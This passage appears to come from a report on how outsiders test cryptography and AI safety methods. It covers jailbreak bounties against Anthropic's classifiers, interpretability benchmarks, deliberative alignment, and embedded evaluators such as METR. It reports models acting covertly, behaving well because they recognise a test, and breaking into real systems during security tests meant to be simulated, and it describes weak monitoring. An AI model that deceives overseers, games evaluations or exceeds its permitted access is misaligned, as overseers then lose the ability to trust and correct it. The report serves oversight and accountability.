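The first row is measured in steps and the other two in basic logic operations, so the rows are not directly comparable. An attack is now practical on the small version but not on the two larger ones. Still, a drop from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ reduces the work of an attack by a factor of about four trillion, which is a severe result for a scheme that experts had been examining for four years. Anthropic also reported a better attack on AES with some rounds removed, and said neither finding affected any system in use.

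Until recently, when a cipher had gone unbroken for ten years, a small number of specialists had worked on breaking it for part of that time. An AI model that can do this work in days could make future review much more thorough. It also makes a clean record from before 2026 somewhat less reassuring, especially for ciphers that few people had studied.

### Has anyone broken Speck since 2018?

No attack on any full version of Speck is publicly known as of 2026. Researchers kept studying it after Google and Linux dropped it, and it became a popular test for machine learning.

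Aron Gohr, a researcher at Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, started this work in 2019 with *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning*. He encrypted many pairs of messages that differed in a fixed way, using Speck with most of its rounds removed, and trained a neural network to distinguish the results from random data. The network detected patterns that standard differential analysis had missed. Gohr used it to recover keys from the smallest version of Speck, reduced from 22 rounds to 11, in about 2³⁸ steps. The best earlier attack on that reduced version took 2⁴⁶.

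Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended the approach to 13 rounds in 2022. In the same year, Alex Biryukov and colleagues attacked 11 rounds without a neural network and recovered the key in seconds. Machine learning had therefore revealed a kind of weakness that human cryptanalysts had missed, and they then found a faster way to exploit it. None of these attacks set a record for the number of rounds, since an attack from early 2018 already covered 15, though it was barely faster than trying every key.

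The version Google wanted, Speck128/256, received less attention, as Ashur had predicted. But Zhuohui Feng and colleagues studied the large versions in 2023, and reduced the computation needed for some attacks by a factor of up to 2¹⁵ (about 33,000). Those attacks still required far too much computation to carry out, and covered far fewer rounds than the 29 that the critics' method of calculation allowed for.

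This record is better for Speck than its critics expected, and it supports Biggers's view that the cipher was technically adequate. Speck is now 13 years old, two years older than SIKE's core method was when it was broken. Its design also tends to fail more gradually. Cryptanalysts usually extend attacks on a cipher made of repeated rounds by a round or two at a time, so users get some warning as the security margin shrinks, whereas SIKE depended on one mathematical problem that a single idea could solve. However, a clean public record can't settle whether NSA knows a better attack. Differential cryptanalysis did not appear in the public record on DES for the cipher's first 15 years.

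### One set of findings published, another withheld

Two announcements in late 2026 tested how public review works when AI developers find the weaknesses. Anthropic published the first set of weaknesses, and outsiders could examine it in full. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld nearly everything about the second set.

The published results concern lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit. Anthropic shared its results with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, the same day the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its opinion. CIRG's 21 members are cryptographers, mostly at universities, who advise on how to disclose and respond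 to broken ciphers.

The most important result is an attack that would run on a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is less serious than it sounds. Its running time grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice. That is far slower growth than cryptographers had assumed, but NIST's standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts. Against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Earlier attacks take much less computation, and even they are impractical.

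CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break older systems with far less effort. It expected the attack to improve soon and advised people to use the strongest versions, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a cipher quickly. Its members had about two weeks for this first assessment and used AI models themselves to estimate how much effort the attack would take. Because they published the assessment, other people can correct it.

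CIRG also asked AI developers to report which attacks they had tried, which systems had held up, and how much work they had put into each one. ISO's experts had wanted similar information from NSA.

The other findings became known in stages. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. In a notice partly reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". British officials confirmed that there was a new discovery. Officials in both countries saw no immediate threat, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) also reports this assessment from the US side.

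On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

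The companies have good reason to wait before publishing an attack, because criminals and foreign governments could use it against systems that people had not yet replaced. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means holding back. Midnight Blue did so with TETRA, telling the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and the public in July 2023. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also supports careful disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing research, which she says would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Shafi Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

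The companies' statement endorses the usual rule, that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". For now, the public has to take the word of the companies and two governments that an attempt has succeeded. This is easier to accept than NSA's request for trust in Speck, because an exaggerated warning would make people spend money on moving early to standards that outsiders have studied in public, while a wrong assurance about a cipher may expose their data. But the statement also contains one assurance, that there is no immediate threat, and outsiders can't check it without knowing which algorithms are weak and how expensive an attack would be. The companies have given no date for releasing that information.

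## What has public testing of published AI safety methods found?

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their attacks on ciphers, but AI developers publish some of the methods they use to make their own models safe, and outsiders have tested several of them. Such testing predates chatbots. In the 2010s researchers learned that tiny changes to a picture could make an image-recognition program mislabel it, and many teams published defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues re-tested thirteen newer ones and defeated them all. In 2025 a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind re-tested twelve published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

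These researchers borrowed cryptography's rule of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. But an AI safety method is harder to examine than a cipher. Anyone can program Speck from its published formula and get exactly the cipher NSA designed. A paper on AI safety may explain its idea just as clearly, but the working version also depends on training data, computing power and a particular model, which developers often keep private. Even a good version protects users only if the developer turns it on in the product. So outsiders may be able to test the idea, the implementation or the effect in the deployed product, and a good result for one doesn't guarantee the others.

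### Anthropic's filter for weapons questions

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets an answer anyway. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field, so it is the most useful kind for someone with little expertise who needs help with many steps.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's defence. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. A language model then produces many examples of each kind, and Anthropic uses them to train two classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. One checks what the user types. The other checks the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic published its constitutions and explained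 the training, but it left out some details to protect the system and kept the classifiers private, so outsiders could test them only by sending questions to Anthropic's system.

Anthropic ran its own test of its classifiers with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Its research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of them worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. A developer that writes its own attacks can miss attacks that others would think of, so Anthropic also ran two tests with outsiders.

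| | Invited bounty | Public challenge, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants | Anyone |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of testing | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The bounty offered up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted as a success if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Anthropic roughly estimated the hours spent on testing from usage logs, with a central estimate of 4,720 and a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417.

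The prototype tested in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A filter that strict will also block many attacks, so the favorable result was little evidence of how well a usable version would resist them.

The public challenge used eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight. Four participants did over the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, it would have found no universal jailbreak, just like the bounty.

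Opening the test to everyone may explain the different results, but the two tests also differed in other ways. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told people whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could repair a weakness once it noticed one. It announced cash prizes only on the third day, which may have drawn more effort towards the end. The table counts only people who passed at least one question, but 13,960 people tried the demo, spending more than 10,000 hours on it in total.

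The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal of the bounty. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues had explained that a person without expertise can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and needs reliable help with most of the steps. That is a sensible way to rank the dangers, but it covers only attackers without expertise. A partial success might be enough for someone with training who is stuck on one or two steps, and the bounty produced several partial successes.

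After paying the four winners of the challenge, Anthropic went back to testing by invitation. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of its safety defenses that it had not yet released (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). It said it kept the programme invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. When the programme ended, participants moved to another invite-only bounty on the new Claude Opus 4 model.

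### How the later versions did

More testing found two general kinds of weakness in the original design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three successors with the original system. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts |
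|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four attacks on the older design worked on every question, as did one attack on the single classifier. No attack worked on every question against the final system, which people tested for about 1,736 hours.

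The final system has the best record, but the numbers are too small to show that it is the strongest. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 serious weaknesses on average. If the attempts were independent, they would find one or none about half the time at that rate, and about 12% of the time at the older design's higher rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between versions, which makes the rates harder to compare.

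The savings are better supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost at about 1%, and in a month-long trial on real traffic the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. (The same page credits the universal jailbreak of 2025 to a bug bounty, while Anthropic's account from that year places it in the public challenge.)

Cunningham and colleagues report a more worrying result in a footnote than in the table. Expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none, but that did not mean better-equipped people would fail too.

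Anthropic also thought it might later face attackers more sophisticated than any it could simulate with a bounty, so in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months.

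As with the signature scheme HAWK, an AI system quickly outdid a long period of human testing, so the earlier clean results are weaker evidence than they seemed. Automation also moves the best testing inside AI companies. Anthropic has promised a fuller account of the system, but for now outsiders know only the result of the comparison, not what the attacks were or how much harmful detail they extracted.

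### An interpretability tool that outsiders could take apart

Sparse autoencoders received a much more thorough public test, because one developer gave away everything needed to run it. They are a tool for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few meaningful parts:

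*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *x* accurately while keeping almost all the *f*s at zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or feature, would match one idea a person could name, such as a particular city or an intention to deceive. If so, a developer could watch for the dangerous features.

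Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published work on the method in 2023 and 2024. Training a full set of autoencoders is expensive, which kept many academics from studying them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, released a free collection of trained autoencoders called Gemma Scope. It covers every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Outsiders therefore had the published method, trained autoencoders and the models they were meant to explain.

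The obvious alternative is a linear probe, one of the simplest methods in statistics. To build one, a researcher collects examples of text with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and finds the weighted sum of the model's activations that best separates the two groups. If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a detector built from their features should beat a probe built from raw activations, at least when the examples are few or poor.

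Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether detectors based on sparse autoencoders improve on ordinary ones, using 113 sets of labelled text. They tested four difficult conditions: very few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. They compared the results of choosing from both kinds of detector with the results of choosing from ordinary ones alone. The autoencoder-based detectors did better on some datasets, but having them available brought no consistent improvement. Autoencoders also looked promising for spotting bad data and misleading correlations, but the team then got similar results with simple methods.

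Before *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the team had published a post with more favorable results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called the new results "substantially more negative" and gave a likely reason why the field had been too optimistic. Developers had judged new autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reproduced the activations, and better scores on that measure did not necessarily make them more useful.

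Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion in its own work. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the detector's training data. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders and took little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith co-wrote with seven colleagues, described a broader "strategic pivot" from reverse-engineering whole models to working directly on safety problems.

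The benchmark was not fully independent of Gemma Scope's developer, Google DeepMind. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked there and had helped to make Gemma Scope. The overlap makes the result more credible here, because the two were publishing evidence against their own tool. In the Speck dispute, by contrast, the designers defended their work and outsiders had to look for its faults.

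Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), who work outside the three labs, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built the data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered 9% of the true features. Researchers can't run this check on real models because nobody knows what the true features are. The experiment's weakness is that artificial data may not resemble the inside of a language model.

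Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite these results. They may reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can detect only what a researcher already has examples of. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out uses on other tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes, included a piece from its fellows programme that called autoencoders "a valuable tool".

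By then Anthropic was also developing a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions alone. If the reconstruction is close, the descriptions must have carried much of the information. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a fluent explanation may still mislead. Kantamneni, who helped lead this work, had been the lead author of the critical benchmark before joining Anthropic. The team released its code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can test the tool, as they could with Gemma Scope.

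In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into understandable components. It now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months. His main reasons were that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less, and that investigators need to know why models have misbehaved. He added that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text were improving, but not enough to be the main line of defence.

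The outside benchmarks probably had some influence on Google DeepMind, since its staff helped write one. It is uncertain whether they influenced Anthropic, because its change came 21 months after Google DeepMind's announcement and Lindsey's stated reasons mostly concern new needs. One result of the public tests did hold up well in practice, since the first stage of Anthropic's final weapons filter is a linear probe.

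### Reproducing a training method without the developer's data

Some safety methods change the model itself, and these are harder for outsiders to test. An example is deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024 and which OpenAI used to train its o1 model. Earlier methods mostly showed a model examples of good and bad answers and left it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches it the rules in four steps:

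1. A model receives a request together with OpenAI's written safety rules, and writes out its reasoning about how they apply before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it has to learn to recall them.
4. The model practises on further requests, and a grader that has the rules rewards good answers.

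OpenAI reported that the method made o1 harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. It released the paper, but not the training examples, the grader, or o1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Other researchers could still try the recipe on open-weight models, and Zijun Wang and colleagues did so in 2025 in *STAR-1*. They wrote their own safety policies, had the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 reason about them, and kept the best 1,000 examples. Training smaller reasoning models on these examples improved their safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered their scores on five reasoning tests by an average of 1.1%. Yichi Zhang and colleagues reported similar gains the same year in *RealSafe-R1*, using 15,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under explicit instructions about when to refuse.

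This is good evidence for the basic idea, because two teams without OpenAI's data got it to work, but it is weaker evidence about o1. Both teams used only the supervised part of the method (the first three steps), and they started from models with poor safeguards, which are easier to improve. They also wrote different rules from OpenAI's. If their models had turned out no safer, OpenAI could have blamed the teams' data.

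Outsiders could send questions to o1, but they could not compare it with the same model trained without deliberative alignment, so they could not tell how much of its good behaviour came from the method. They also could not check the most distinctive claim, that the model reasons through the rules before answering, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning.

OpenAI removed some of these obstacles in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and said it had used deliberative alignment to train them. Anyone can run them and read their full reasoning. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller one. But it kept the training data private and did not release a version from before the safety training, so outsiders still can't make a clean comparison of the models before and after it.

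OpenAI made that comparison itself in September 2025 with Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation to which it gave special access. They used a form of the method to discourage models from secretly breaking rules or hiding information. In their tests, the o3 model acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it. The researchers warned that the trained model was also more likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may account for part of the drop. The public can't repeat this published result because OpenAI never released the specially trained o3.

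### From the published idea to the product in use

Public testing has been most useful for checking ideas. Researchers needed only open models and modest computing power to show that written safety rules can improve a model's reasoning, and that sparse autoencoders often do no better than much simpler tools. They didn't need the developer's permission and could publish whatever they found.

The results of testing implementations depended on what the developer released. Outsiders could examine each Gemma Scope autoencoder directly and test it for as long as they liked. With Anthropic's weapons filter, they could only submit questions, during periods that Anthropic set and against success criteria that it wrote. Testing a running system still exposed problems that nobody could have found by reading the paper. One bounty report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that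 the classifiers had worked and that the attack succeeded because Anthropic had installed them incorrectly.

The public has had the most difficulty testing how safety methods work in deployed products. Only Anthropic can measure how often its filter blocks harmless requests in real traffic, and it decides where the filter runs. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Attacking the filter or studying the published method would not have revealed this, since the filter may have worked perfectly wherever it was on. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report.

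Linux was easier to check in this respect because anyone could read the kernel's code and see whether Speck was in it. Donenfeld could propose deleting it without asking Google for access. An AI company runs its filters on its own servers, so outsiders need the company to give them access before they can see whether a filter is on.

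## Who checks what AI developers do not publish, and on what terms?

AI developers let a few outsiders examine some of their unpublished models, data or documents. In such a restricted review, the developer accepts the reviewers, and both sides agree on the terms beforehand. Anthropic began its most far-reaching arrangement of this kind in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November.

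Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for not publishing more. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the information and tell the public what they conclude. Readers still have to trust the evaluators' judgement, so it matters who picked them and what they were free to say.

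In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Another person pointed out that the facts a company most wants to protect can be the same ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

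### METR's place inside Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information, but it cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

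METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors fund it, and AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026. METR therefore doesn't depend financially on Anthropic's goodwill, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission.

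*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that it is not. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's later reports on Anthropic were critical enough to weaken the objection about social ties, but they don't resolve the one about revocable authority.

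### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI gave each group a limited task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
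- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analysing what happens inside models during training. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

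Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms, so they are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| What does the reviewer see? | Employee-like access to internal information and tools | A few models with their full reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
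| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace |
| What can the developer hold back? | Some sensitive information, but not a whole report | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Must the developer act on a bad finding? | No | No |

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing anything it finds about that model. If the model turned out to deceive the people supervising it, the finding would go to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that receives the full report, but not to the public. This is the most serious limit in the agreement, because outsiders can at least run their own tests on released models.

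Transluce can publicly report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Apollo Research has similar terms, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

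*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also included time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit, but harder to justify when a finding only embarrasses the company.

The pilot also falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than his pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and hoped the pilot would lead to something closer to the original commitment. Transluce expects a follow-up assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

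### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative review published so far came from an older and weaker arrangement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models it had in July. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The argument has several steps:

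1. The models probably can't do much serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause great harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. If there is misalignment that Anthropic has missed, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic was least confident in the last step. It rated its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model had severe, general misalignment that nobody had detected.

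*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which is close to Anthropic's first step, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This makes METR's agreement a poor guide to later models, because each new generation is more capable and the case for low risk gets weaker unless the other steps become more convincing.

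METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The methods could fail, for example, because a model may recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Anthropic listed this among the report's limitations, saying that models might notice tests more often than it believed.

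METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can learn this from METR's review, but they still can't see the examples or judge how much they matter.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new terms. It had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review appear, but if it had vetoed the review, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

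### More access, more redaction

METR had much more access for its next assessment, published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models might make them more capable faster than it can learn to control them.

In its public report, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".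 Both descriptions are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how close the speedup was to a factor of two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger. Anthropic had revised its threshold for the automation of AI research since its previous risk report.

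Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore lacked much of the evidence they most needed to form their own opinion.

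An earlier METR exercise, in February and March 2026, had gone better in this respect. It assessed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research are unusually valuable to competitors.

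Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible and not just a verdict. Cotra accepted that outside scientists would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would also help people tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company. Cotra acknowledged that companies' trade secrets would make complete openness impossible. The November assessment shows how large that exception can become when the developer decides what counts as confidential.

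The companies do have reason to worry about leaks, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place they could be stolen from. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### What a reviewer can make a developer do

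When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that the comparison leaves out the supervisors' power. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interview, reports her as saying that supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers and in extreme cases close it, while evaluators at an AI company can only investigate and report. Hill thought that if the company also chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their advice, they would resemble an internal compliance department.

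Hill also said that bank supervision has serious faults. Supervisors have failed to prevent major bank collapses, and critics have often accused them of being too close to the banks. Power to intervene would prevent a developer from simply ignoring METR's judgements, but it would not make those judgements more accurate.

Developers have sometimes acted on reviews voluntarily. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found the report did not support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for them, so readers can see what its criticism changed. METR promised another update if the final public version of the report differed in a way that affected its opinion.

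In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in 2026.

Even preparing for a review can expose a problem. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were meant to be simulations. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's review, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case. They might not have found it otherwise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about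 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Can employees speak freely to reviewers?

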